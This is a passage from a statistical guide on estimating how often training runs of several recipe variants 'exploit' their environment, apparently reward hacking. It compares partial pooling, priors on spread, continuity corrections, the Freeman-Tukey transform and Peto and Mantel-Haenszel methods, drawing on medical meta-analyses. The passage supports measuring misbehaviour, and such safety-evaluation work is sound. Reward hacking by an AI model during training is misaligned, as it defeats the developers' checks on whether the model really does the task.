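Suppose one of E's two exploiting runs had stayed clean. The combined rate would be 2 in 50, or 4%, and the chi-square statistic would fall from 5.67 to 3.13. Chance alone produces about 4, so the moment estimate of ρ would be negative. The team would set it to zero and pool completely. If E had instead had a third exploit, M would fall to about 6:

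| Exploits in E's ten runs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment estimate of ρ | −0.024, set to 0 | 0.0465 | 0.146 |
| Prior strength M | infinite | 20.5 | 5.9 |
| Estimate for E | 4.0% | 10.6% | 21.9% |
| Estimate for A | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

From each column to the next, E's own rate rises by 10 points, while its partially pooled estimate rises first by 6.6 points and then by 11.3. Pooling should reduce the effect of luck in single runs, but here a single run changes both E's rate and the weight on that rate. All three columns are quite likely, since a variant with a true p of 20% has one exploit in ten runs 27% of the time, two 30% and three 20%.

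The likelihood also gives little evidence on whether the variants differ. With an average of 6%, the five observed counts have a probability of 0.54% if M is 20.5 and 0.53% if the variants do not differ at all.

The moment estimate would often fail even if the fitted model were exactly right. Suppose μ is 6%, M is 20.5, and the team trains five new variants ten times each. The estimate of ρ is negative in 34% of such experiments. In another 17%, the whole table contains a single exploit, which gives an estimated M of 440. In a further 8%, there are no exploits and the formula divides zero by zero. So in 59% of these experiments, the team would pool completely or almost completely, or would have no estimate, although the other variants' evidence is worth only about 20 runs.

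### One run per variant

A team might train fifty variants once each instead of five variants ten times. It would then learn nothing at all about the spread. A variant's single run exploits with probability p, and p is itself a draw from the beta distribution. Averaging over the possible values of p gives:

P(exploit) = B(α + 1, β)/B(α, β) = α/(α + β) = μ

Each run is therefore a coin toss with probability μ of an exploit. If T of the k variants exploit, the likelihood is μ^T · (1 − μ)^(k − T), which does not depend on M. The same likelihood holds for any distribution of p with mean μ, not just the beta. For example, a family in which every variant has p = 6% produces the same distribution of data as one in which 6% of variants always exploit and the rest never do.

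Fifty variants with one run each can estimate the average exploit rate μ. With 3 exploits the estimate is 6%, and its standard error of 3.4 points already allows for any spread between variants, since no two runs share a variant. But the estimate for a variant that exploited is (Mμ + 1)/(M + 1), which is 53% with M = 1, 10.4% with M = 20.5 and 6.1% with M = 1,000, and the data fit every value of M equally well. A full Bayesian analysis does not solve this. If the priors for μ and M are independent, the posterior for M is the same as its prior.

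A regression on the learning rate could still detect a trend in the fifty runs, because it needs only the average at each learning rate. It would give almost no information about the leftover spread s.

Estimating the spread requires pairs of runs of the same variant. The chance that both runs in a pair exploit is 0.36% with no spread and 0.62% with ρ = 0.0465. If the team trains 25 variants twice each, the chance that at least one variant exploits in both runs is 8.6% with no spread and 14.4% with that spread. Two seeds per variant are enough to estimate the spread in principle, but exploits are so rare that the runs seldom provide any evidence about it.

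### When every count is zero

Suppose all five variants stay clean in all ten runs. The lack of scatter doesn't show that the variants are alike, because identical variants with a low p and very different variants with a low average are both likely to produce it. The likelihood reaches its maximum of 1 at μ = 0, where M has no effect.

If the average exploit rate μ were 6%, the probability of fifty clean runs would be 4.5% if all variants had the same rate, 7.7% with the spread given by M = 20.5, and 73% if 6% of variants always exploited and the rest never did. At any fixed average, an all-clean table is more probable when the variants differ, even though its lack of scatter suggests that they are alike.

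The upper bound for variant A therefore depends on how similar the team assumes the variants are. If they are identical, A has in effect had 50 clean runs and its 95% bound is 5.8%. Using a spread of zero, if software reports one for this table, amounts to the same assumption. If the variants are unrelated, only A's own ten runs count and the bound is 26%. If the other forty runs count as a quarter of a run each, A has in effect had 20 runs and the bound is 13.9%; if they count as half a run each, it is 9.5%.

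The average exploit rate across the wider family is even less certain. If every variant either always exploits or never does, ten clean runs of a variant give the team no more information than one. In that case, the upper bound on the average is still 45% after five variants have come out clean.

### A prior on the spread

The usual remedy is a weakly informative prior on the spread, which makes extreme values improbable without fixing the spread in advance. Günhan, Röver and Friede (2018) use one in *Meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*, for trials that compare a treatment with a control. Their spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the treatment's effect across trials, in log odds. Its prior is half-normal, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero, with scale 0.5. This puts half of the probability below 0.34 and 95% below 0.98. They describe a τ of 0.25 as moderate,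 0.5 as substantial and 1 as large.

They tested the method on simulated sets of two, three or five trials with a true spread (τ) of 0.28. The risk of an event without treatment was between 0.5% and 5%, and half of the trials had fewer than about 150 patients. For each number of trials, they simulated 13 sizes of treatment effect 10,000 times each. Maximum likelihood underestimated the spread, while the models with the half-normal prior slightly overestimated it. Maximum likelihood also failed to converge in some simulations, most often when many trials had a count of zero.

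Two real data sets on liver transplants in children show the same contrast. In four studies with 23 deaths among 345 patients, maximum likelihood estimated a spread of 0.00, while the two models with the prior estimated 0.28 and 0.30. In three studies of a lymphatic disease after the transplant, with three cases among 210 patients, maximum likelihood estimated 0.00 and both models with the prior estimated 0.33. The zero estimates also made the maximum likelihood intervals for the treatment effect too short.

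The figure of 0.33 is almost exactly the prior's median, 0.34, so three cases of disease hardly moved it. With the prior, the results still reflect uncertainty about the spread instead of treating the spread as zero. *From mechanism to phenotype* (2026), a paper on basket trials, argues more generally that Bayesian models do not solve the small-sample problem. They give more weight to the prior when data are sparse, which can stabilise the estimates without necessarily making them more precise.

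Averaging over the spread does keep the choice of method from depending on a single run. In the earlier small calculation, which treated M values of 5, 20.5 and 100 as equally likely beforehand, E's estimate was 10.6%. It falls to 5.6% if E has one exploit and rises to 17.0% if it has three, compared with 4.0% and 21.9% from the moment estimate. If E has one exploit, A's estimate is 2.9%, so the model still separates A from E.

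The scale of the prior needs more thought for training runs than for drug trials. Günhan and colleagues chose theirs partly by fitting their model to 37,773 meta-analyses from Cochrane's database, where 95% of the estimates of τ were below 1.05. No comparable collection exists for training recipes. Their τ also describes how much a treatment's effect differs between trials, and they deliberately do not pool baseline risks. Exploit rates are closer to baseline risks, which can differ much more than treatment effects.

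Around an average of 6%, a standard deviation of 0.34 in log odds puts about two thirds of variants between 4.4% and 8.2%. The beta distribution fitted to A to E has a standard deviation of about 1.1 in log odds, and the half-normal prior gives only a 2.4% chance of a spread at least that large. Using that prior here would pool the five variants more strongly than their counts justify. Jiang and colleagues' two settings, with seven and two exploiting runs out of ten, differ by 2.2 in log odds. Those counts are noisy, but they are a reason to allow for large differences. A half-normal prior with scale 1 has a median of 0.67, and a spread of that size puts about two thirds of variants between 3% and 11%. This prior also gives a 5% chance of a spread above 1.96.

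The form of the prior on the spread also matters. Analysts often choose an inverse-gamma prior because it makes the computation convenient, and give it tiny parameters to make it neutral. Zhou and Ji (2024) warn in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* that this prior can still be quite informative and lead to an estimate of the spread that is too low. A half-normal prior on the standard deviation, or a similar prior with heavier tails, is safer.

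### The dispute over basket trials

Cancer researchers have argued since 2013 about whether a trial can estimate the spread between its patient groups well enough to pool them. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (Berry, Broglio and colleagues, 2013) compared running a separate trial for each group with running a single trial and analysing it using a hierarchical model, which estimates the variance of the groups' log odds from the results.

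Berry Consultants, a firm that designs such trials, illustrates the appeal of partial pooling with four groups of 20 patients whose true response rates are 19%, 21%, 24% and 26%. The standard deviation of the true rates is 3.1 points, but that of the observed rates averages about 9.1 points. The highest observed rate averages 32.8%, well above the true maximum of 26%. Partial pooling corrects this exaggeration by moving the observed rates closer together.

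The same example also shows why the spread is hard to estimate. If all four groups had a true rate of 22.5%, their observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 8.6 points on average. A single trial cannot distinguish 8.6 from 9.1. With 200 patients per group, the standard deviation in the firm's simulation drops to 4.0 points, much closer to the true spread.

Freidlin and Korn found in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* (2013) that the hierarchical model did not work well in their simulations, because the outcomes seemed to contain too little information to determine whether pooling was appropriate. They wrote that simple pooling may still be useful where there is a strong scientific reason to expect similar activity in all groups.

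Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, put the disagreement into numbers. They simulated trials with four groups of up to 30 patients, in which a response rate of 20% meant that the drug was useless and 35% that it was promising. They set each method's threshold to give 10% false positives when the drug worked in no group, then ran 5,000 simulated trials for each pattern of true rates. The hierarchical model used the same prior as Berry and colleagues:

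| True response rates | Result | Separate analysis | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four groups | Power | 72% | 97% |
| 45% in two groups, 20% in two | False positives | 10% | 40% |
| 45% in three groups, 20% in one | False positives | 10% | 55% |
| 35% in one group, 20% in three | Power | 72% | 57% |

The last row is the most worrying for a team with one bad variant among several clean ones. Pooling made the differing group harder to detect and raised false positives in the other three from 10% to 26%.

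Chu and Yuan explain that the unit of observation for the spread is the group, so adding patients to each group cannot make up for having too few groups. Suppose a team knew the log odds of its five variants exactly, and log odds across the family were normally distributed. The 95% interval for the family's standard deviation would still run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample value. With ten variants it would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times, and with fifty from 0.8 to 1.2. This fits Freidlin and Korn's finding, as Chu and Yuan report it, that the hierarchical model cannot estimate the spread accurately with ten or fewer groups.

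A better prior helped only a little. With a half-normal prior on the variance, false positives fell from 40% to 33% in the second row of the table and from 55% to 49% in the third. Yet in the second row, the final estimate of the variance with this prior was 0.45, and the true value was between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on the divisor. Estimates from individual trials will often have been further off. But some of the false positives probably came from the threshold, which Chu and Yuan had set for the case where the drug works nowhere.

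Zhou and Ji's simulations support this explanation. They used four groups of 20 patients and aimed for at most a 5% chance of any false positive in the trial. When this limit applied only to a drug that works in no group, the model with moderate pooling required a 94.6% probability that a drug worked in a group before declaring it effective there. When the limit also applied to drugs that work in some groups, the threshold rose to 99.6%. Without pooling, it was 98.2% in both cases. The stricter threshold controls false positives but removes much of the benefit of pooling. Pooling still increased power when the drug worked in every group, but usually reduced it when the drug worked in only some.

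Berry Consultants, which defends pooling, concedes that the model performs poorly when one group is unlike all the others, but says designers can calibrate a trial to balance this risk against the benefits of pooling. Zhou and Ji, who also defend pooling, argue that a prior favouring similar groups expresses a belief that the groups are similar, so cases in which they are should count for more. Opponents of Berry and colleagues could accept that reasoning, because it relies on knowledge from outside the trial.

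Chu and Yuan's own solution is to stop estimating the spread. They calculate it from the chi-square statistic with a formula fixed before the trial:

variance = exp(−5.98 + 6.83 · ln(chi-square))

A statistic of 2.4 gives a variance of 1, and a statistic of 4.6 gives a variance of 80, which is practically no pooling. In the four-group simulations, setting the variance this way kept the false positive rate at 11% and 12% in the second and third rows of the table. When all groups responded, power was about 80%, compared with 97% for the hierarchical model. The highest false positive rate was 20%, when the drug was moderately effective in three groups.

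The formula is steep, which is a problem for rare events. One exploit more or less in E moves the team's statistic between 3.1 and 5.7, although a team with five variants would have to recalibrate the constants. Daniells and colleagues also found that this method was too cautious when they drew the true rates at random. It had 79.2% power, compared with 81.5% for separate analysis, and almost the same false-positive rate.

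### More variants or more seeds

A team that can afford fifty runs has to divide them between variants and seeds before it knows the spread. With an average of 6% and a true M of 20.5, the divisions compare as follows:

| Variants × runs | 50 × 1 | 25 × 2 | 10 × 5 | 5 × 10 | 1 × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the family's average, in points | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Typical error for one trained variant if μ and M are known, in points | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
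| Pairs of runs of the same variant | 0 | 25 | 100 | 225 | 1,225 |

Running a second seed per variant barely reduces the precision of the family's average. A team that has to decide about one particular recipe should use most of its runs on that recipe. The design in the last column has the most pairs but only one variant, so it gives no estimate of the spread between variants either.

None of these divisions measures the spread well. With five variants and ten runs each, the moment estimate of ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nearly twice the true value of 0.0465. Reducing the standard deviation to half the true value would take roughly 120 variants with ten runs each, or about 59,000 GPU-hours at the 49 GPU-hours per run that Deng and colleagues' larger model used.

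For normally distributed measurements and a fixed total number of runs, the variance of the estimate of ρ is proportional to:

(1 + (n − 1)ρ)²/(n − 1)

The variance is smallest when n is 1/ρ + 1, or about 22 runs per variant if ρ is 0.0465. At that ρ, ten runs per variant raises the variance by only about a fifth above the minimum. When variants differ more, the best design has more variants and fewer runs of each. But the formula requires a guess at ρ, which the runs are meant to estimate, and it assumes there are enough variants to estimate ρ at all.

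With fifty runs, ten variants of five runs each is a reasonable compromise if the team wants to pool. It gives up little precision on the average and doubles the number of variants that can show a difference. The prior on the spread will still determine much of the result, so the team should choose it before training and also report the estimates under a narrower and a wider prior.

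## Zero counts: continuity corrections and likelihoods that need none

If a team trains ten variants five times each and the average exploit rate is 6%, about three quarters of the variants will show no exploits. The beta-binomial model can use these zero counts directly. Many standard methods for combining results cannot, because they first convert each count to log odds, which are minus infinity for a zero count. Analysts usually add a continuity correction, typically 0.5, to the counts. With only ten runs per variant, this correction can double the estimated exploit rate.

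### What adding a half does

The inverse-variance method is a very common and simple way of combining results, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook. For exploit counts it starts with each variant's log odds and their approximate variance:

log odds = log(x/(n − x))

variance = 1/x + 1/(n − x)

The analyst then averages the log odds, weighting each variant by one divided by the variance of its log odds, and converts the average back to a probability. Variant E, with 2 exploits in 10 runs, has log odds of −1.39, a variance of 0.625 and a weight of 1.6. Variant C, with 1 exploit, has log odds of −2.20 and a weight of 0.9. Variants A, B and D have no exploits, so calculating their log odds requires the logarithm of zero and calculating their variances requires division by zero.

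The analyst can leave out the three clean variants or correct them. Most programs automatically add 0.5 to every cell of a table that contains a zero, as Deeks and colleagues note. A cell is one of the table's counts, here the exploiting runs or the clean runs of a variant. Variant A then has 0.5 exploits and 10.5 clean runs, which gives it log odds of −3.04 and a weight of 0.48. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

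| Method | Pooled exploit probability |
|---|---|
| Total exploits divided by total runs | 6.0% |
| Log odds, 0.5 added to A, B and D | 10.2% |
| Log odds, 0.5 added to all five variants | 12.4% |
| Log odds, A, B and D left out | 15.7% |

The main cause is the weights. Without a correction, a variant's weight is n · q(1 − q), where n is its number of runs and q is its observed exploit rate. At low rates, each extra exploit raises both the variant's log odds and its weight in the average. When the analyst corrects only the clean variants, E has 20% of the runs but 41% of the weight, while the three clean variants together have 60% of the runs but 36% of the weight. With equal weights for all five variants, the same corrected log odds would give a pooled rate of 7.3%.

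A smaller correction makes the pooled estimate worse. StatsDirect, a statistics program, lets users enter their own constant, and its manual page *Meta-analysis Options* mentions advice to use one smaller than 0.5. The weight of a corrected zero variant roughly equals the constant, so the clean variants drop out of the average as the constant shrinks. Adding 0.1 to A, B and D gives a pooled probability of 12.0%, and adding 0.01 gives 14.9%.

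More variants do not help either. Suppose the team had very many variants, each with ten runs and a true p of 6%. If 0.5 were added to each zero count, the pooled estimate would settle at 9.6%. The error comes from having few runs per variant, so adding variants only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

### Likelihoods that need no correction

The binomial likelihood needs no correction for zero counts. If a variant has exploit probability p, ten clean runs have probability (1 − p)^10, which is 54% when p is 6% and 17% when p is 16%. The three clean variants are about 29 times as probable at 6% as at 16%, and leaving them out discards this evidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all five counts gives a constant times p^3 · (1 − p)^47, which is highest at p = 3/50.

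The beta-binomial and logit-normal models need no correction either, because they average the same probability over the values that p may take.

The counts in a medical review, *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Shafeen, Al Qahtani and colleagues, 2026), have almost the same pattern as those in the team's table. The review covers lasting heart weakness in children who had had a severe inflammatory illness after COVID-19. There were three cases among 432 children in ten groups, and seven groups had none. The logit-normal model estimated the rate at 0.69%, the same as 3/432, while models with a continuity correction gave estimates between 1.62% and 2.23%.

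The researchers had planned to use corrected log odds but changed the main analysis during peer review, after seeing how much the result depended on the correction, and they reported that the change was made after the fact. Their preferred model's 95% interval, 0.22% to 2.13%, is what a single group of 432 children with three cases would give, so the model had in effect pooled completely. They note that the estimated variance between groups was at or near zero and that three cases provide little information about it. A binomial likelihood handles zeros correctly, but it does not make up for this lack of data.

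Counts of one can also distort the inverse-variance method. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, combined five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal. The two smallest each had one infection among fewer than 50 people. Inverse-variance averaging of log odds, allowing for differences between studies, gave 4.27 infections per 1,000 people, while the logit-normal model gave 1.95. The normal approximation overstated the precision of the two small studies, which inflated the estimated spread between studies and raised the average.

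### The Freeman-Tukey transform

Some analysts replace log odds with a scale on which zero has a finite value. The most popular is the double arcsine transform, which Freeman and Tukey proposed in 1950:

θ = ½ · [arcsin √(x/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((x + 1)/(n + 1))]

For x = 0 exploits in n = 10 runs, the Freeman–Tukey double-arcsine transform gives 0.153. Its variance depends almost entirely on the number of runs, so variants with equal numbers of runs get equal weights, however many exploits they had. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) applied the transform to sentiment-classification accuracies because some were close to 100%, where the variance of log odds is unstable.

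For the team's five variants, the Freeman-Tukey transform gives a pooled probability of 3.3%, about half of 3/50. On the transformed scale, a variant's first exploit adds 0.22 and its second only 0.12, so E's second exploit has little effect on the estimate. The plain arcsine transform, arcsin √(x/n), gives 2.4%. With a very large number of variants that all had p = 6% and ten runs each, the Freeman-Tukey estimate would settle at 3.6%. The Freeman-Tukey transform avoids the weighting problem of corrected log odds, but its estimate is too low where theirs is too high.

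Unequal numbers of runs cause a worse failure, because the transform then puts each variant on a slightly different scale. A variant with no exploits in 10 runs has θ = 0.153, while one with 1 exploit in 100 runs has θ = 0.120, so the variant with no exploits appears to have the higher rate. *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis* (Röver and Friede, 2022) shows the same reversal in real data from the hepatitis example. A study with 32 infections among 16,557 people had a higher rate than one with 1 among 676, but a lower θ.

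Converting the average back to a probability requires a single number of runs, and no choice is right when the numbers differ. Schwarzer and colleagues used the conventional harmonic mean, which was 85, although the studies ranged from 29 people to more than 200,000. With it, the pooled infection rate was exactly zero, with an interval from zero to zero, even though every study found infections. The geometric mean gave a rate of 1.59 per 1,000 and the arithmetic mean gave 1.96.

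Röver and Friede argue that the problem arises as soon as the analyst transforms the proportions, so a better way of converting back cannot solve it. In one of their examples, four studies ranging in size from 10 to 10,000 all have an observed rate of exactly 10%, yet the combined interval can exclude 10%. They accept that the transform works for a single proportion, its original purpose, but for combining studies they suggest the plain arcsine or a one-stage model such as the logit-normal. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer the one-stage model. A team with ten runs of every variant would avoid the reversals but would still get 3.3%.

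### Comparing two environments

Teams often want to know whether a change reduces exploits. Suppose the team patches the flaw in its environment and trains E, C and A ten more times each with the patch. The two environments are the arms of the comparison:

| Variant | E | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits in 10 runs, old environment | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploits in 10 runs, patched environment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

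The usual summary is the odds ratio, the odds of an exploit with the patch divided by the odds without it. A value of 1 means the patch makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it reduces exploits. Comparing the arms within each variant is fair because both arms then contain the same recipes. Variant A is a double-zero variant, with no exploits in either arm.

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the counts without calculating an odds ratio for each variant. Let a and b be the exploiting and clean runs with the patch, c and d those without it, and N the total runs of the variant. The combined odds ratio is:

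sum of (a · d/N) divided by sum of (b · c/N)

The lower sum is 10 × 2/20 + 10 × 1/20 + 0 = 1.5. The upper sum is zero because no patched run exploited, so the odds ratio is 0. The method needs a correction only when a cell is zero in every variant, because the logarithm of the odds ratio and its usual standard error are then undefined.

According to *Yusuf et al. (1985)*, a page on the metafor statistics package, Peto's method became known through a 1985 analysis of beta blockers. It compares the observed number of exploits in the patched arm with the number expected if the patch did nothing. E had two exploits in 20 runs, so one would be expected in the patched arm. C had one, so 0.5 would be expected, and A had none. The expected total is 1.5, and the observed total was 0. The variance of the observed number would be 0.47 for E and 0.25 for C, or 0.72 in total. The log odds ratio is −1.5/0.72,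 or −2.07, and the odds ratio is 0.13.

For the inverse-variance method, the analyst has to add 0.5 to every cell. This changes E's odds ratio from 0 to 0.16 and C's to 0.30, and A gets an odds ratio of exactly 1. The results depend on whether A is included:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel, no correction | 0 | undefined |
| Peto | 0.13 | 0.01 to 1.3 |
| Inverse-variance with 0.5, A left out | 0.22 | 0.02 to 2.2 |
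| Inverse-variance with 0.5, A included | 0.32 | 0.04 to 2.3 |

An exact calculation gives only weak evidence that the patch worked. If the patch did nothing, both of E's exploits would fall in the old environment 24% of the time and C's one exploit would fall there 50% of the time, so all three would fall there 12% of the time. The corresponding exact interval for the odds ratio runs from 0 to 2.4, so the patch may have removed the exploit or done nothing.

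Programs can apply these methods differently. metafor's *Comparison of the Mantel-Haenszel Method in Different Software* analyses 18 trials of treated catheters and gets an odds ratio for infection of 0.299. Three other programs give 0.317 because they add 0.5 to tables with a zero, which the method does not require. In the team's example, the same default would change the Mantel-Haenszel result from 0 to 0.21. A report should therefore state the correction as well as the method.

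### Unequal arms

Teams often have more runs in one arm than in the other, for example because they reuse old runs or test a new patch heavily. Suppose a variant has 10 runs in the old environment and 40 in the patched one, none with an exploit. Adding 0.5 to every cell gives exploit odds of 0.5/40.5 with the patch and 0.5/10.5 without it. The odds ratio is 0.26, so the patch appears to cut the odds of an exploit by about three quarters even though there were none in either arm.

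An arm-size correction removes this artefact by adding to each cell its arm's share of the variant's runs. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the shares as n1/(n1 + n2) and n2/(n1 + n2). In the example, the correction adds 0.8 to each cell in the patched arm and 0.2 to each cell in the old arm. The odds are then 0.8/40.8 and 0.2/10.2, which are equal, so the odds ratio is 1. When the arms are the same size, both shares are 0.5, as in the ordinary correction.

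Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert studied this correction in *What to add to nothing?* (2004; erratum 2006). They found it better than the fixed 0.5 when arms were unequal, according to Deeks and colleagues. They also proposed a correction based on the odds ratio in studies that had events in both arms, which the team could not use because none of its variants had exploits in both environments.

### Do double-zero variants carry information?

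Deeks and colleagues advise the standard practice of leaving out studies with no events in either arm when the summary is an odds ratio or a risk ratio. Such a study does not show which arm has the higher risk, or by how much. It also has no effect on the exact calculation. If A had no exploits in 20 runs, the patched arm must have had none, so A's counts have probability 1 for every odds ratio and do not favour any of them.

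The best-known dispute over this practice concerned the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia). In 2007 Nissen and Wolski combined 48 trials to test whether it caused heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. Their use of Peto's method effectively discarded the 25 trials without a cardiovascular death in either arm. In *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that such trials contain information about the odds ratio. Their method keeps every odds ratio for which simulated data could plausibly match the observed tables. In their simulations, the resulting intervals had the intended coverage, and the double-zero trials affected them.

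The evidence a clean table provides about the patch depends on the assumed baseline, here A's exploit probability in the old environment. If that probability can be arbitrarily small, a clean table is compatible with every odds ratio, since a tiny probability multiplied by ten is still tiny. If it comes from a distribution shared with the other variants, very small values are less plausible, and the clean patched runs become weak evidence that the patch works. Under the distribution fitted earlier (mean 6%, prior strength 20.5), A's ten clean runs in the old environment lower its expected probability to 4%. Ten clean patched runs then have a probability of about 70% if the patch does nothing and 100% if it removes the exploit.

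So A's data are about 1.4 times as probable if the patch works completely as if it does nothing. But the corrected inverse-variance method gives A an odds ratio of 1, which moves the combined result towards no effect, from 0.22 to 0.32.

This sharing of baselines is risky when the arms are unequal. The team's three variants together had 3 exploits in 30 old runs and 0 in 30 patched runs. If the patch did nothing, all three exploits would fall among the old runs 12% of the time. Suppose the team now trains A another thirty times with the patch and every run is clean. The totals become 3 in 30 and 0 in 60, and the probability drops to 3.5%. But if A never exploits in either environment, those thirty runs contain no evidence about the patch. Deeks and colleagues similarly warn against inferring a lower risk in the larger arm of a double-zero study, because the investigators chose the arm sizes.

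A double-zero variant matters much more for the absolute difference in exploit rates. Without A, the difference is 15 points, because the old environment produced exploits in 15% of runs and the patched one in none. With A, it is 10 points. A team that wants to know how many exploiting runs a patch would prevent across its recipes should include A. But Deeks and colleagues report, from simulations by Bradburn and colleagues, that standard intervals for such differences are too wide when events are rare and have little power to detect a real effect.

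*Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* surveyed medical systematic reviews from 2015 to 2020. Of the 169 with double-zero studies, 125 left those studies out, and 108 of the 125 did not discuss how this might affect the results. Xu and colleagues reanalysed 442 meta-analyses with double-zero studies and found that excluding those studies can change both the direction and the statistical significance of a result, according to the GRADE Working Group's *A Not-So-Non-Event?* (2020).

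Including double-zero trials with a correction can also mislead. In an example with the drug heparin, *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency* added these trials with an arm-size correction, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The paper gives this as a reason to include such trials, but part of the change may come from the correction, which counts every double-zero trial as evidence of no difference.

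### What the simulations found

In simulations, Bradburn and colleagues (2007) found that many common methods were biased when events were rare. The worst were the inverse-variance methods and Mantel-Haenszel with 0.5 added. When fewer than 1% of people had the event, Peto's method had the least bias, the most power and the best coverage, meaning its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. These results held only when the arms were similar in size and the effects were not very large. Sweeting and colleagues also found Peto's method best at these low rates.

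Exploit counts often fail these conditions. The team's average rate is 6%, and a successful patch might have a very large effect, which Peto's method cannot represent properly. If the arms are the same size and each variant has one exploit, always in the old environment, the method gives an odds ratio of e^(−2), or 0.135, whether the team has three variants or three hundred. Adding variants narrows the interval around 0.135, even if the patch removes the exploit completely. For rates above 1%, Bradburn and colleagues found that Mantel-Haenszel without a correction, logistic regression and an exact method performed best.

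Kuss (2015), in *Statistical methods for meta-analyses including information from studies without any events*, compared methods that use double-zero studies without a continuity correction. The simulations used settings from published meta-analyses to resemble real data. Kuss recommended beta-binomial regression, concluded that it could improve on Peto's method for very sparse data, and advised against any further use of continuity corrections or methods that ignore double-zero studies.

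The most detailed recent test supports part of this advice. In *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026) simulated 12 scenarios with 10,000 meta-analyses each. The median number of studies per meta-analysis was three or nine, and 1%, 2% or 5% of untreated patients had the event. Typical studies had about 50 patients per arm, so an event rate of 1% gives an expected 0.5 events per arm. This is close to the 0.6 exploits expected in ten runs of a variant with p = 6%.

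They tested three beta-binomial models. The standard one averages each arm over all studies and then compares the two averages, so it ignores which arms came from the same study. A new version keeps the two arms of each study paired. The third is similar to the new version but handles the arms separately. For comparison, they also ran an inverse-variance method with a continuity correction.

The inverse-variance method produced an answer in every run, but it had the strongest and most frequent bias and very little power. With few studies, its intervals covered the true value more than 97% of the time because they were often very wide. The standard beta-binomial model converged in about 95% of runs in most scenarios, and the other two in 88% to 95%. With few studies and a 1% event rate, the standard model's intervals covered the true value only 90% of the time, while coverage for the other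 two stayed close to 95%. With more studies and a 2% event rate, coverage for all three fell to between 91% and 93%.

Mathes and colleagues generated their data from the model that the inverse-variance method assumes, which makes that method's poor results more convincing. But the convergence figures overstate how well the beta-binomial models worked, because some runs that counted as converged gave absurd estimates that an analyst would have rejected. In one example with seven studies, the model that handles the arms separately gave a log odds ratio of about 4 × 10^14, while the new version gave −0.29 and the inverse-variance method −0.27. In another example, with very large differences between studies, only the new version failed. The researchers generally prefer the new version, and advise against the other two when some studies have arms of unequal size.

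They also reanalysed 60 trials with 9,044 patients that compared stroke counts after heart bypass surgery with and without a heart-lung machine. The inverse-variance method dropped the 35 double-zero trials, which had no strokes in either arm, and gave a result much closer to no difference than any of the beta-binomial models did. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the dropped trials, because the inverse-variance method also added a correction to trials with a zero in one arm. Kuss had earlier used a bypass surgery example, also with 35 double-zero trials, in which a beta-binomial analysis found a clinically relevant advantage for operating without the machine.

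Cochrane's handbook still recommends Peto's method for very rare events, and Deeks and colleagues say that differences between studies should be a secondary concern when data are sparse. Kuss includes those differences in the model from the start. A team with a few exploits in total usually needs to know first whether there is any sign of an effect, and an exact test answers that without modeling the spread between recipes. To predict what the patch will do for another recipe, the team needs to estimate that spread, and the beta-binomial model is the better starting point.

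### Uses for a correction

The simulations are strong evidence against using a correction in the main analysis, but most analysts still use one. In the survey of reviews from 2015 to 2020, 263 of the 305 with zeros in a single arm used a continuity correction. When *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials* compared the Mantel-Haenszel method with a fixed correction against the same method without one and against logistic regression, the odds ratios differed by a factor of 1.25 or more in about 30% of the meta-analyses.

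Corrections remain popular partly because they are simple. Anyone can reproduce the team's 0.22 with a calculator, and the method never fails to converge. When the arms are equal in size, the correction usually moves each variant's odds ratio towards 1 and overstates its variance, so a patch that still shows a clear benefit probably does work. This reasoning does not apply to arms of unequal size or to a single exploit rate, which the correction raised from 6% to 10% in the five variants.

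A correction is also useful as a sensitivity check. Shafeen and colleagues kept their original analysis for this purpose and repeated it with constants of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. A team can do the same with its exploit counts. If the conclusion changes with the constant, the clean variants influence it too much for the team to rely on a method that needs a constant. The team should choose its main method before it sees the number of zeros, since the choice can change the conclusion.

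Even the beta-binomial model would estimate an infinite log odds ratio if there were no exploits in the patched environment, which is another case of separation. Firth's penalty keeps the estimate finite. Like a continuity correction, it in effect adds half an exploit, but the total it adds depends on the number of parameters, whereas the total from a continuity correction grows with the number of variants. For one common probability across A to E, the penalty adds half an exploit and half a clean run in total, so the estimate is 3.5/51, or 6.9%. A continuity correction adds the same amounts to every variant, and dividing the totals gives 5.5/55, or 10%. If the team had trained fifty variants once each, with the same three exploits, the penalised estimate would still be 6.9%, but the corrected one would be 28%.

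## How an unlike variant biases a pooled estimate

A beta-binomial model can use zero counts without a correction, but it still moves every variant's estimate towards the average probability μ. For a variant whose true p is far from μ, this adds a systematic error. If the team knows μ and M, it can calculate the size of that error.

### The bias for one variant

The partially pooled estimate is (Mμ + x)/(M + n). A variant has np exploits in n runs on average, so its average estimate is (Mμ + np)/(M + n). Subtracting p gives the bias:

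bias = M/(M + n) · (μ − p)

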